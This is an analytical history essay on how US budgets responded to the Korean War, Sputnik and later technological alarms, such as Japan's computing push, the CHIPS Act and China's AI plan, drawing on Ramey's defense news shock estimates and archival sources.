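| Quarter | Main news | Ramey's defense news shock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1949, fourth | Ceiling on the defense budget falls from $15 billion to $13 billion | –$2 billion |
| 1950, first | – | none recorded |
| 1950, second | More military aid for allies | $7.7 billion |
| 1950, third | North Korea invades South Korea | $179.4 billion |
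| 1950, fourth | China enters the war | $124 billion |
| 1951, first | Small changes in the timing of the buildup | $4.1 billion |

Ramey's dating rule places news of the Soviet bomb in the last quarter of 1949, when her estimate of the change in expected defense spending is negative. The drop came from Truman's lower budget ceiling and shows only that the bomb had not led the press to expect a bigger budget. In December, *Business Week* even connected the ceiling with "less fear of early war".

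Ramey's entry for the spring of 1950 probably overstates new spending. It counts $2 billion a year in military aid for four years, but Congress had already voted $1.3 billion for such aid the year before. If people expected that level to continue, only about $0.7 billion a year was new, and the entry would fall to less than $3 billion.

Ramey's last two entries for 1950 make China's intervention look more important to the budget than it was. Chinese troops entered the war in the autumn and drove the American-led forces back from the far north of Korea. Ramey averaged the forecasts that appeared in each quarter. Expected spending rose from $27.5 billion a year in mid-July to a long-term level of $50 billion by the end of September, so the third-quarter average was well below the level expected at the end of the quarter. The rest of the summer's increase appears in the fourth quarter.

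Comparing individual forecasts avoids this problem. Before the invasion, the press expected defense spending of about $15 billion a year. The September forecast was about $324 billion higher in total over the ten fiscal years to 1960, before discounting. The December forecast, made after China entered the war, added only about $30 billion more. More than nine-tenths of the increase was therefore forecast before the Chinese attacked. These totals depend heavily on Ramey's assumption that the higher spending would last ten years. In September 1950 officials could only guess that it would last "maybe for a decade, maybe a generation".

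The second supplemental was only partly a response to China's entry into the war. *Business Week* had reported on September 2, before China entered, that the administration was preparing to ask Congress for another $10 billion to $15 billion that fall or in January. China's entry probably made the request somewhat larger and easier to pass, and it certainly increased the sense of urgency. By mid-December the press expected spending to reach $60 billion a year, or about 20 percent of national output.

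Spending never reached that share. The threat of a wider war seemed to recede in 1951, and in January 1952 the administration spread the program over a longer period. Defense spending peaked at about 14 percent of GDP in fiscal year 1953, up from about 5 percent in 1950. That was well under half the share in the Second World War, but a very large increase for a country fighting a limited war. The number of people in uniform rose from about 1.5 million to about 3.6 million.

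### Taxes, controls and the Defense Production Act

In 1940 the United States could build weapons with idle workers and factories. Far fewer were idle in 1950, so a big increase in military orders was more likely to push up prices and take materials from civilian industry. Truman asked Congress in July for economic powers like those Roosevelt had used in the Second World War, and signed the Defense Production Act on September 8.

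The act let the government put defense orders ahead of others, allocate scarce materials and requisition supplies. To increase production, the government could lend to firms, guarantee their loans, or promise to buy what new plants made. Such a promise was useful to a company that feared demand would vanish when the war ended. The act also allowed controls on wages, prices and consumer credit. Congress later let some of these powers lapse, but the provisions on priority orders and on expanding industrial capacity remain in use.

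Truman imposed general price controls only after the Chinese offensive. He declared a national emergency in December 1950, and his officials froze most prices and wages the next month. Congress paid for much of the buildup through taxes. It raised personal and corporate income taxes in September 1950, added an excess profits tax in January 1951, and raised taxes again that October. Truman, who had refused to risk a deficit for defense in 1949, was now asking voters to accept higher taxes and controlled prices.

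### Why Truman changed course

#### Evidence of Soviet intentions

Many of those involved said the budget rose because of what they had learned from the invasion about Soviet intentions. Until then, the case for rearming had rested mostly on Soviet capabilities. In April 1950 the Joint Chiefs told Johnson that they could analyze those capabilities fairly accurately but could not be certain about intentions. A skeptic could accept every figure in NSC-68 and still doubt that Joseph Stalin would risk a war.

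That position was harder to defend after June 25. Poole writes that in earlier crises the Communists had relied on diplomatic pressure, subversion or guerrillas. In Korea they sent an army across an established border for the first time, and American leaders assumed that Moscow had either ordered the attack or allowed it. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told a House committee in July that this was "a fundamental change" and had altered their estimate of what the country needed. Truman later wrote that he had thought of the 1930s, when weak responses encouraged Germany and Japan to go further.

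Ojserkis takes a similar view in *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*. He dates the decision to rearm to the twelve weeks between June 25 and September 19, 1950, and gives Truman, rather than the military, the decisive role. He argues that the administration was mainly worried about Central Europe, where Soviet conventional forces were much stronger. Korea mattered because it suggested that Stalin might be willing to use force in Europe too.

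The timing supports this explanation, since Truman was still defending a small budget in May 1950. His later statements are weaker evidence, because they conflict and he had political reasons for each. In July 1951 he told Congress that some increase in the military budget should and would have come without Korea, though probably a smaller one. He was asking for money at the time and had to justify a buildup that went far beyond Korea. In January 1953, when he was leaving office and defending his record, he told a journalist that without Stalin's "greatest error" the United States would have "completely disarmed", as it had after the First World War.

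#### A different group of advisers

Fordham argues that Truman had already decided to rearm before the invasion, because the balance of opinion within his administration had changed. Supporters of small budgets lost influence in the winter and spring of 1949–50. Nourse resigned in November 1949, and Leon Keyserling, who thought the economy could support much more defense spending, took over the Council of Economic Advisers. Nitze replaced Kennan as head of policy planning in January. At the end of March, at the State Department's suggestion, Truman moved Frank Pace, who had proposed the 1949 defense cuts, from budget director to secretary of the army.

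Fordham also points to signs that the White House was preparing for rearmament. Charles Murphy, one of Truman's closest aides, was planning a presidential speech based on NSC-68. On June 8 Truman welcomed a proposal to bring the diplomat Averell Harriman to the White House, partly to coordinate "the implementation of various phases of NSC 68". Between November and May, White House staff dropped national health insurance and two other major domestic proposals from their list of urgent legislation. Fordham thinks they did this to make room for rearmament, although the proposals had made little progress in Congress.

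If Fordham is right, the contrast between the two shocks is partly misleading, because fiscal conservatives held the key posts at the time of the atomic test but had lost them by the time of the invasion. According to him, Samuel Wells and other historians claim that the Soviet bomb and the Communist victory in China drove the administration toward NSC-68. His own explanation fits the timing better, since Truman approved a budget cut a week after announcing the Soviet test, so the news cannot have persuaded him to rearm right away.

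But Fordham's evidence is stronger on the direction of policy than on the size of the change. On May 23 Truman told his new budget director to keep questioning the NSC-68 program, which he said was not as large as some people thought. Fordham takes this to mean that Truman had accepted an increase and was unsure only about the amount. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's history reads the same remark as a sign that he might accept a limited increase but was not planning a major buildup. The amount matters here, and in late May *Business Week* was reporting talk of a rise of "a billion or two".

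The Pentagon's plans were also fairly modest. Before the war began, the Joint Chiefs were drafting force goals to meet the aims of NSC-68. Officials estimated in August that these goals would require about $27 billion for the armed forces in fiscal year 1951 and slightly less by 1955. That was twice the existing budget but only about half of what the press was forecasting by the end of September. Even Truman's support would not have guaranteed the money. Fordham acknowledges that most of Congress wanted further cuts in the spring of 1950, and that nobody can know whether it would have passed a large program without the war.

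#### Korea's money and Europe's defense

A more skeptical explanation is that officials used the war to sell a program they had designed for Europe. Nitze had worried about Europe's defenses since the spring of 1949, when he and European officials estimated that stopping a Soviet attack at the Rhine would cost $45 billion. He expected Congress to provide only $1 billion in military aid. Acheson later doubted that a large expansion would have happened if the Russians had not been "stupid enough" to instigate the attack on South Korea.

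How the government spent the money supports part of this account. In June 1953 *Business Week* put the cost of the fighting in Korea at about $5 billion a year, according to Ramey's extracts. Total defense purchases were then running at about $53 billion. By that measure, the fighting accounted for less than a tenth of defense spending and about an eighth of the increase since early 1950. The share was probably higher in the first year, when the armies were moving back and forth across the country and the rest of the buildup had barely begun.

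Much of the rest went to forces meant to deter or fight the Soviet Union. The United States sent four divisions to Germany, expanded its bomber force, built new aircraft carriers and enlarged its nuclear weapons plants. In September 1950, *Business Week* reported that a quick end to the fighting in Korea would make no real difference to planned spending. Spending fell after the armistice of July 1953, but the Pentagon still expected to spend about $38 billion in fiscal year 1955, nearly three times the budget of early 1950.

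Officials may still have been acting in good faith. If they believed that Stalin had approved one invasion and might try another in Germany, it made sense to spend most of the money on Europe. Some were frightened in private as well as in public. Stuart Symington, who ran the mobilization planning agency, wrote to Truman in January 1951 that the Soviets would attack when they were ready. Officials also didn't have a finished program that they needed only an excuse to carry out. NSC-68 contained an argument and a general direction, but the force goals and costs were still incomplete when North Korea attacked.

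The evidence best fits a combination of these explanations. The Soviet bomb led Truman to order the review that became NSC-68, and changes among his advisers gave the officials who wrote it more influence. Without the invasion, they would probably have won an increase of a few billion dollars, perhaps more if Truman and Congress had accepted the Joint Chiefs' goals. The invasion led both to accept a much larger sum within about three months.

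## What did Sputnik change, and what did it leave alone?

After the Korean War, defense spending settled at between $35 billion and $40 billion a year, and by the summer of 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower was struggling to hold it to $38 billion. On October 4 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, a 22-inch, 184-pound metal sphere that circled the earth about every ninety minutes and sent out a radio signal. The launch is a clearer case of a capability shock than the Soviet atomic test, because no war followed it within a year. Within twelve months of the launch, the United States set up a civilian space agency, an agency for advanced military research and a large program of federal aid to education. The defense budget rose by about $2 billion, or 5 percent.

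### What Eisenhower knew

The United States and the Soviet Union had both promised to launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research program that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Sputnik was a simple substitute for a much larger Soviet satellite that was late, according to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race*. Ryan and Keeley (2017) write in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that the administration knew a Soviet satellite would probably reach orbit by the end of 1957. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, made the same point on October 10, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957). His analysts had estimated in November 1956 that the Soviets could launch a satellite any time after November 1957.

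The rocket was more worrying than the satellite. In August the Soviets had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and a rocket that could put Sputnik into orbit could also carry a warhead to the United States. In *The President's News Conference* of October 9, Eisenhower (1957) acknowledged that the Soviets had a very powerful rocket but pointed out that nobody knew how accurate it was. He said the satellite itself did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota".

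Eisenhower could not show reporters his best evidence, the photographs that American U-2 spy planes had been taking of the Soviet Union from 70,000 feet since 1956. *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024), says the photographs showed a missile program still in early testing, with no preparations to deploy weapons. The Soviets were at most a few months ahead. Each flight covered a strip only 125 miles wide, so the photographs were not conclusive. But Eisenhower was also confident because he expected bombers to remain the main means of nuclear attack for another five years, and the United States was much stronger in bombers.

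Eisenhower also knew that the Soviet lead in satellites resulted partly from American choices. The administration had chosen to build a new rocket for its satellite, Vanguard, so that the work would not delay military missiles and scientists could share the results abroad. The approved cost rose from $22 million to $110 million, but nobody asked for money to finish sooner. In September 1956, an Army rocket reached a height of 682 miles. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told Eisenhower four days after Sputnik that the Army could have orbited a satellite a year or more earlier.

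Quarles also saw an advantage in the Soviets launching first. Eisenhower wanted satellites that could photograph the Soviet Union because he thought U-2 flights were so provocative that he would have considered similar Soviet flights an act of war. Sputnik passed over nearly every country and none protested, which made it easier to argue that satellites were free to fly over any country.

At the October 10 meeting, Arthur Larson, head of the government's information agency, asked whether the country should try to be first at the next great step, such as putting a man in orbit or reaching the Moon. Eisenhower replied that the United States could not try to outdo the Russians in every field of research.

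### Alarm in Washington

Leading members of Congress disagreed. Senator Stuart Symington called Sputnik more proof of growing Communist superiority in missiles and blamed Eisenhower's spending cuts. Richard Russell, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the Soviets now had "the ultimate weapon", according to a NASA history. *Life* magazine published "The Case for Being Panicky". Some critics stood to gain. Symington and Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, both hoped to win the Democratic presidential nomination in 1960, and arms companies and scientists hoped for more federal money.

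The public was calmer. In October 1958 the social psychologist Donald Michael went through the surveys at a seminar in Washington, summarized in the International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958). Pollsters had asked these questions after the launch:

| Survey | Question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion Research Corporation | Where does the United States stand against Russia? | Dangerously behind, 13%; behind but will catch up, 36%; at least level, 46% |
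| Gallup, in Washington and Chicago | Was Sputnik a blow to American prestige? | Yes, 50% |
| Gallup | Who will make the next great scientific advance? | The United States, 60% |
| *Minneapolis Star and Tribune*, in Minnesota | Could the United States launch a satellite within 30 days? | Yes, 65% |
| Sidney Hollander Associates, in Baltimore | How did the Russians do it? | Don't know, 54%; they try harder, 25%; they are better at such things, 10% |

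Many Americans had little understanding of what had happened. In Baltimore, about 17 percent of people had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and weeks of newspaper coverage barely changed that. Another survey, by the pollster Claude Robinson, found that 95 percent of Americans had heard of Sputnik, but 40 percent had dismissed it without serious thought. Robinson headed the Opinion Research Corporation, so his survey is probably not independent of the one in the table.

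American Heritage magazine reports that Gallup also found half of Americans thought the Soviets were ahead in missiles. This agrees with the Opinion Research Corporation's survey, in which 49 percent thought the United States was behind. Most of those people expected it to catch up, so the findings don't necessarily contradict the picture of a calm public.

Several of these surveys covered only one or two cities, and the journalist Samuel Lubell thought that people in New Jersey were more worried than they let on. Eisenhower's approval rating fell from 79 percent in January 1957 to 57 percent in November, but he had also sent troops to enforce school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas, and the economy was weakening. Robinson concluded that the drop had come in the summer and that Sputnik had not added to it.

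Michael thought any trauma had occurred in Washington, where officials judged public feeling by the newspapers. Eisenhower may have done the same. On November 7 he told the National Security Council he had just received information that fear had "pervaded the population". Officials and members of Congress were therefore responding to more public fear than the surveys had found.

### What the government did

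At first the administration changed almost nothing. Eisenhower quietly told the Army to prepare a satellite launch, but on October 26 *Business Week* reported that the defense budget was "still nailed at $38-billion", according to Ramey's press extracts. A week later the new secretary of defense, Neil McElroy, was relaxing the Pentagon's spending limits. On November 3 the Soviets launched a second satellite, which weighed 1,121 pounds and carried a dog. By November 23 the press expected defense spending of $39 billion to $40 billion in the next fiscal year, and $42 billion to $43 billion within three years.

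| Date | Step | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1957 | Eisenhower appoints a science adviser and announces a single director for missiles | little new money |
| February 1958 | Defense Department creates the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | mostly existing military space projects |
| By March 1958 | Congress approves more money for defense contracts in the current fiscal year | $1.3 billion |
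| July 1958 | Eisenhower signs the law creating the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) | about $330 million for its first fiscal year |
| September 1958 | Eisenhower signs the National Defense Education Act | $1.6 billion over four years, as proposed |
| Fiscal year 1959 | National Science Foundation's budget roughly triples | $134 million |
| Fiscal year 1959 | Defense spending rises above the earlier plan | about $2 billion |

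McElroy created ARPA to stop the Army, Navy and Air Force from competing over space projects. NASA soon took over the civilian ones, and ARPA turned to missile defense and to research too speculative for the armed services. In the 1960s it paid for the computer network that developed into the internet.

NASA grew out of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a research agency founded in 1915. Eisenhower at first wanted to leave space to the military. When a Republican senator proposed a lunar probe in February 1958, Eisenhower answered, "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!" His science adviser, James Killian, persuaded him to accept a civilian agency. Both chambers of Congress unanimously passed the final bill creating NASA less than four months after Eisenhower proposed it.

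The education act paid for science and mathematics teaching, foreign languages, graduate fellowships and student loans. The $1.6 billion proposal also included money for the National Science Foundation, so the last few sums in the table overlap.

Even if every item was new spending, the response to Sputnik cost a little under $3 billion a year, or roughly 0.6 percent of GDP. The Korean War had raised defense spending alone from about 5 to about 14 percent of GDP. After Sputnik, defense spending fell from roughly 10 percent of GDP in 1957 to 9 percent in 1960.

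Part of the extra defense money only covered higher prices. The White House's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records Eisenhower saying on November 4 that a budget above $38 billion was inevitable. Military leaders had settled on that figure in early 1955. Prices had risen 6 percent since then, so the same forces would have cost a little over $40 billion, about what the press came to expect for fiscal year 1959.

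Ramey's defense news series gives these estimates for the period. She records no shock in the quarters left out.

| Quarter | Main news | Ramey's defense news shock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1957, fourth | Sputnik | $10.3 billion |
| 1958, first | Further increase in defense spending | $0.7 billion |
| 1959, first | Crisis over Berlin | $1.5 billion |
| 1960, second | Soviets shoot down a U-2; Paris summit collapses | $2.9 billion |
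| 1961, first | Kennedy favors larger conventional forces | $7.7 billion |
| 1961, second | Moon program | $31.1 billion |
| 1961, third | New crisis over Berlin | $3.5 billion |
| 1961, fourth | Tension over Berlin eases | –$1 billion |

Ramey's entry for Sputnik equals about 2 percent of a year's GDP, compared with about 60 percent for the invasion of South Korea. Ramey counted ten years of extra spending for Korea and four for Sputnik, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

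Her Sputnik estimate compares a forecast that rises from $38.6 billion in fiscal year 1958 to $43 billion in 1961 with a baseline of $38 billion a year. The forecast was accurate, since actual spending was $41.2 billion in 1960, against a forecast of $41.5 billion, and about $43.2 billion in 1961. The baseline is more doubtful. In February 1957, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson predicted a rise of at least $1 billion for fiscal year 1959. If people still expected $39 billion a year from that year on, the shock falls from $10.3 billion to about $7.5 billion.

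Other evidence supports a lower baseline. The Pentagon had overspent badly in 1957, and in August its spending reached an annual rate of nearly $42 billion. The White House ordered it back to $38 billion, and officials canceled contracts and delayed deliveries. After Sputnik they eased these limits, and in December spending jumped to a rate of nearly $40 billion. Sputnik's first effect on the defense budget was therefore to end a squeeze. Nobody knows whether Eisenhower could have kept it going for three more years.

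### What Eisenhower cut back or refused

The largest proposal came from a committee that Eisenhower had appointed. In April 1957, six months before Sputnik, he had asked for a study of a $40 billion plan for shelters against nuclear attack. The committee, named after its first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, expanded the study to cover the whole nuclear balance. Paul Nitze, who had led the work on NSC-68, helped draft the report.

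The committee presented its findings on November 7, four days after the second Soviet satellite went up. It warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. It recommended dispersing and protecting the bombers, raising the planned number of ICBMs from 80 to 600 and of intermediate-range missiles from 60 to 240, and building fallout shelters across the country. Not counting the shelters, the most important measures would cost $3 billion to $5 billion a year for five years.

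Eisenhower agreed that the bombers needed better protection, but he gave shelters low priority because he doubted that the nation could survive as an organized society if an attack destroyed half its cities and industry. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told the National Security Council on November 7, 1957, that the country could "write off" its European allies if it built shelters for Americans alone. Eisenhower also asked whether the program would require economic controls, which he had abolished on taking office. He said that an American government, unlike the Kremlin, could not adopt the whole report without regard to its effect on citizens.

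Eisenhower rejected a "Manhattan project" for missiles, a single crash program like the one that built the atomic bomb. His advisers had told him that moving the work out of the armed services would delay it. In the spring of 1958, the program stood at 130 ICBMs, far below the 600 the Gaither committee wanted, and the National Security Council was discussing additions.

At the National Security Council's meeting of November 14, 1957, Pentagon officials presented a budget that stayed within $38 billion by cutting the Army from 998,000 people to 850,000. They then listed the armed services' additional requests, which totaled about $4.8 billion in new spending authority. The Gaither committee's first and second priorities would have added roughly $2.8 billion and $1.9 billion for fiscal year 1959, though some of this may overlap with the services' requests. By these measures, Eisenhower conceded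 less than half of what his own officials requested.

Like NSC-68, the Gaither report said little about whether Soviet leaders would risk a war. Nothing comparable to the invasion of South Korea happened in 1957 or 1958, so Eisenhower could keep treating a surprise attack as unlikely.

### The missile gap

The Gaither report was secret, but in December the *Washington Post* published a summary that described the United States as "in the gravest danger in its history". Democrats began to speak of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in ICBMs that would soon leave the country exposed. The charge was unfair to Eisenhower. Missile spending had risen from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957, and the Air Force was already developing two ICBMs when Sputnik launched.

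Eisenhower could not easily disprove the claim. Allen Dulles suggested telling the public that the United States could photograph the Soviet Union from a great height, but Eisenhower refused to expose the U-2, so his critics could go on assuming the worst. In March 1959 they were demanding permanently higher defense spending, but Eisenhower held spending at about $41 billion. After the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960 and a summit meeting in Paris collapsed, the Senate added $1.5 billion to his request.

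Senator John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap that autumn and won. In his first months in office he asked for more missiles and larger conventional forces. During 1961, photographs from the first American reconnaissance satellites showed that the Soviets had deployed only a handful of ICBMs, so the United States was well ahead.

Belief in a missile gap sustained part of the Sputnik alarm for more than three years, an unusually long time for an event that harmed nobody. But it added little money until Kennedy took office. Ramey's entries from early 1958 to the end of 1960 total about $5 billion, and she links most of that to Berlin and the failed summit.

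### Gagarin, Cuba and the Moon

The first American satellite reached orbit on February 1, 1958, after a Vanguard rocket exploded on its launch pad in front of the press. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 31 satellites. Foreign opinion only partly recovered. The U.S. Information Agency's *Impact of US and Soviet Space Programs on World Opinion* (1959) found that people in much of the world thought the space race was about even, whereas before Sputnik they had taken American superiority for granted. The agency doubted that anything less than the most massive or spectacular successes would change their minds.

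Eisenhower did not think such successes were worth their price, and Kennedy at first had doubts too. In March 1961 NASA asked him for money to begin work on the Apollo spacecraft, and he put off the decision. On April 12 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the earth. Five days later Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, where Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. On April 20 Kennedy asked Johnson, now his vice president, to find a space program that promised dramatic results and the United States could win. On May 25 he asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade.

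The delay in March is good evidence that the events of April changed Kennedy's mind. It is harder to say which event did so, because only eight days separated Gagarin's flight from Kennedy's request to Johnson. Kennedy turned to space because of Gagarin's flight. The Bay of Pigs embarrassed him and gave him a reason to want a success soon, but he might well have made the same decision without it. In his speech he compared the recent Soviet achievements to Sputnik and stressed their effect on opinion in other countries. He was mainly concerned with prestige, whereas the alarm of 1957 had been largely about missiles.

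Congress hardly debated the cost. In July, *Business Week* reported that a ten-year, $35 billion space program was moving through Congress "swiftly and almost casually". Ramey puts the program's present value at $29.9 billion, nearly three times her figure for Sputnik, and includes it in her series even though it was not defense spending.

Much of the difference arises because she counts ten years of Moon money, at $3.5 billion a year, but only four years of money for Sputnik. The first four years of the Moon program come to about $13.3 billion. She also treats all the Moon money as new, although NASA was already receiving nearly $1 billion a year. Subtracting that amount leaves about $9.5 billion over the four years, slightly less than for Sputnik.

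The Moon program did eventually bring a larger increase. NASA spent $5.9 billion in 1966, or 4.4 percent of the federal budget, according to the *Distillations* magazine article *Sputnik Fever* (2014). That was about 0.7 percent of GDP, an unusually large share for one civilian project, which is why AI spending is often compared with Apollo. Congress had begun to resist well before the 1966 peak. In the summer of 1963, *Business Week* expected it to cut perhaps $500 million from NASA's $5.7 billion request.

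### How much of this did Sputnik cause?

Much of what followed Sputnik was already under way. The Air Force was working on a reconnaissance satellite. The main missile programs had begun years earlier, and in July 1957 the National Security Council had reviewed their projected costs through fiscal year 1963. The Gaither study had begun that April. Sputnik made all of these more urgent and harder to cut, but the United States would have had satellites and ICBMs within a few years anyway.

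Sputnik's role in the education act is harder to judge. Marion Folsom, the secretary of health, education and welfare, later recalled that he and Eisenhower had decided before the launch to emphasize science and mathematics. But Congress had failed to pass aid for school building in each of the previous two years, mainly because of disputes over desegregation. After Sputnik, members of both parties wanted to be seen helping the country catch up, and the administration had a plan it could present as a defense measure. Political scientists call such a moment a policy window, a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Eisenhower's plan might have reached Congress without Sputnik, but its chances of passing would have been much worse.

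Even after Sputnik, Congress did not enact the college scholarships Eisenhower had proposed. He had asked for 10,000 a year, and the Senate voted for 23,000, but the House replaced them with loans, and its version became law.

Sputnik's effect on defense spending is harder to separate from other causes. A recession had begun in the late summer of 1957, and by June 1958 *Business Week* attributed the coming rise in federal spending mostly to the effort to end it and less to the space race. Rising prices and the overspending of 1957 would also have made the $38 billion ceiling difficult to keep, even without Sputnik. Sputnik probably added between $1 billion and $3 billion a year to defense spending by 1960, much of it for missiles.

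The case that Sputnik changed policy is strongest for NASA. Before Sputnik, Eisenhower kept the American satellite project small and saw no need for a civilian space agency. He still opposed one in early February 1958, when members of Congress were already introducing rival plans, but he proposed NASA two months later. Without the alarm over Sputnik, the armed services would probably have kept running most of the space program.

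Apollo depended on that decision, since Kennedy needed an organization that could take on the job in 1961. But Sputnik alone was not enough to start a Moon program. Larson raised the idea six days after the launch, and for the next three years Eisenhower saw no good reason to pay for it. Approval required another Soviet first and a president who valued prestige more than Eisenhower did.

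## How often has a later alarm led to a surge in spending?

Sputnik is famous partly because NASA and the Moon landings followed it. An alarm that leads to nothing leaves no agency behind, and people soon forget it. Looking back from the great mobilizations therefore can't show how often an alarm leads to one, even though an alarm came before each. If a country has had thirty alarms and three mobilizations, the rate is one in ten, even if an alarm came before all three. Estimating the rate requires listing the alarms first, then looking at what governments spent.

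Careful lists can have the same flaw. Amodeo and Briganti, who used share prices to estimate changes in expected defense spending, looked for events that had shifted its path. They took some from Ramey's series, found others by asking a language model for examples, and checked each one by hand. Of their twelve events, six are attacks, wars or military campaigns, two are elections, and four are budget laws or automatic cuts. None is a display of a rival's capability. The list shows what kinds of events have moved the defense budget, but it can't show how many alarms failed to.

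The two largest increases on the list followed attacks. Investors expected defense contracts to rise by 63 percent after September 11, 2001, and by 27 percent after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, they expected a rise of only 4 percent. The 2001 figure comes from just 14 companies and looks high. Congress did vote $40 billion within three days of the attacks, but defense outlays rose by only about a third over the next two fiscal years, and some of that increase paid for the invasion of Iraq.

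Another way to find alarms is to look for the phrase "Sputnik moment", which people usually use before they know what will follow. *Bad Idea*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticizes commentators for declaring one every few years, usually when another country reaches a technical milestone. In June 2025, ChinaFile's *Is China About to Produce the Next ‘Sputnik Moment’?* asked a panel where the next might come from and suggested fields from quantum computing to flying cars. With so many candidates, the phrase alone is a poor guide to government spending.

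### Japan's computers and chips

In October 1981, Japanese officials presented plans for a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason and understand speech. Japanese companies were already taking market share from American makers of cars, televisions and memory chips, and some American computer scientists warned that computing would be next.

Two years later the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (formerly ARPA), announced its own program in machine intelligence. The agency's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), put the cost at $50 million in fiscal year 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, and about $600 million over five years. The program would begin with a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots, and a system to help commanders manage a battle around an aircraft carrier.

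Supporters of the program pointed to the Japanese project, which probably made the money easier to get, but DARPA based its case mainly on military needs. Its plan describes a radar that failed in a recent conflict when four approaching aircraft suddenly flew off in different directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four, and programmers took several days to correct the fault. DARPA wanted computers that could adapt to such surprises. War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, also traces the program to the armed forces' need for much faster computers.

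The $600 million planned for DARPA's program came to about 0.003 percent of GDP a year, roughly a two-hundredth of the response to Sputnik. The agency had spent a little over $1 billion by 1993. Most people consider the program a failure, according to *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (2004), a Times Higher Education review of a book about it. Japan's fifth-generation project did no better. Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, puts its cost at $850 million by 1992 and says it produced no breakthrough on the main technical problems.

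There was more reason to worry about chips. Japanese companies overtook American ones in worldwide chip sales in about 1986, and early the next year a Pentagon advisory board warned that the armed forces would come to depend on foreign suppliers. Fourteen American companies then founded SEMATECH, a joint research venture in chip manufacturing. In December 1987 Congress agreed to pay about half its costs, which came to around $100 million a year, or 0.002 percent of GDP. The payments ended in 1996. American firms had regained the lead by then, but it is uncertain how much SEMATECH contributed. Demand had shifted toward microprocessors, in which Intel was strong, and South Korean companies were taking the memory market from the Japanese.

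### "Our generation's Sputnik moment"

By late 2010, American leaders were worried about China. Live Science's *What Exactly Is a 'Sputnik Moment'?* reports that Senator John Kerry and President Barack Obama were both using the phrase to argue that the United States had to catch up in clean energy and other technologies. That November, Energy Secretary Steven Chu warned that China and other countries were trying to take the lead in fields from wind power to high-speed rail.

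"This is our generation's Sputnik moment," Obama said in his State of the Union address on January 25, 2011. *Obama Will Invoke Sputnik in the State of the Union Tonight* (Mooney, 2011) published the passage in advance. Obama recalled that NASA did not exist when Sputnik went up, and he credited investment in research and education with the American recovery.

In the same speech, Obama proposed freezing annual domestic spending for five years. The Nation's *The ‘Sputnik Moment’ That Wasn’t* argued that this threatened more economic stagnation and that the new Sputnik moment was visibly empty from the start. Obama wanted more money for research and clean energy within the frozen total, but Republicans had just won the House and wanted deeper cuts. That August he signed the Budget Control Act, which began with $917 billion in cuts over ten years, divided between defense and other programs.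 Amodeo and Briganti estimate that investors lowered their expectations for defense contracts by 6.5 percent.

Shortly before the speech, the government had committed about $90 billion to clean energy in the stimulus law of February 2009. But Congress passed that law to fight a recession, and no comparable spending followed the warnings about China.

### A weapons test and a shortage of chips

In the summer of 2021 China tested a weapon that flew around the world and released a hypersonic glide vehicle, which can maneuver at more than five times the speed of sound. Such a weapon could approach the United States from the south, while American warning radars mostly face north. The *Financial Times* first reported the test in October. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he did not know whether it was "quite a Sputnik moment" but thought it was very close to one.

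The following March the Pentagon asked for $4.7 billion for hypersonic research, up from $3.8 billion the year before. But its requests were already growing by about $600 million a year, from $2.6 billion for fiscal year 2020. On that trend, the new request would have been about $4.4 billion, so only about $300 million of the increase could be due to the test. Russia had also begun firing hypersonic missiles at Ukraine that month.

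Fear of dependence on foreign chips led to much more spending, though no single event set off that fear. Factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, make most of the world's advanced chips. In June 2020, members of Congress introduced a bill to subsidize American chip factories. Congress passed a version the following winter but provided no funds. By then the pandemic had contributed to a chip shortage that was forcing carmakers to stop production lines. President Joe Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on August 9, 2022, twenty-six months after the first bill was introduced.

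The act provided $52.7 billion over five years, or about 0.04 percent of GDP a year, including $39 billion to subsidize factories. A tax credit for chip plants added an estimated $24 billion. Congress also authorized far more for scientific research but later appropriated much less than that. The Commerce Department completed most of its large factory awards only in late 2024.

Supporters of the CHIPS Act often presented it as an answer to China, but the shortage that helped it pass mostly involved older, cheaper chips and had little to do with China's actions. The act is therefore weak evidence of what a capability shock can achieve.

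### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

In China's case, the United States was the rival. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, a Chinese player who was then the best in the world. On July 20, 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee popularized the view that Ke Jie's match was China's Sputnik moment and that it set off a rush to catch up with the United States.

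The most direct evidence comes from two professors who had advised the government on the plan and spoke to *The New York Times*, which did not name them. Quartz summarized them as saying that the Go defeats had played a role. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, reports that they called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their AI strategy immediately. Both accounts rely on the same *Times* article, so they are not independent.

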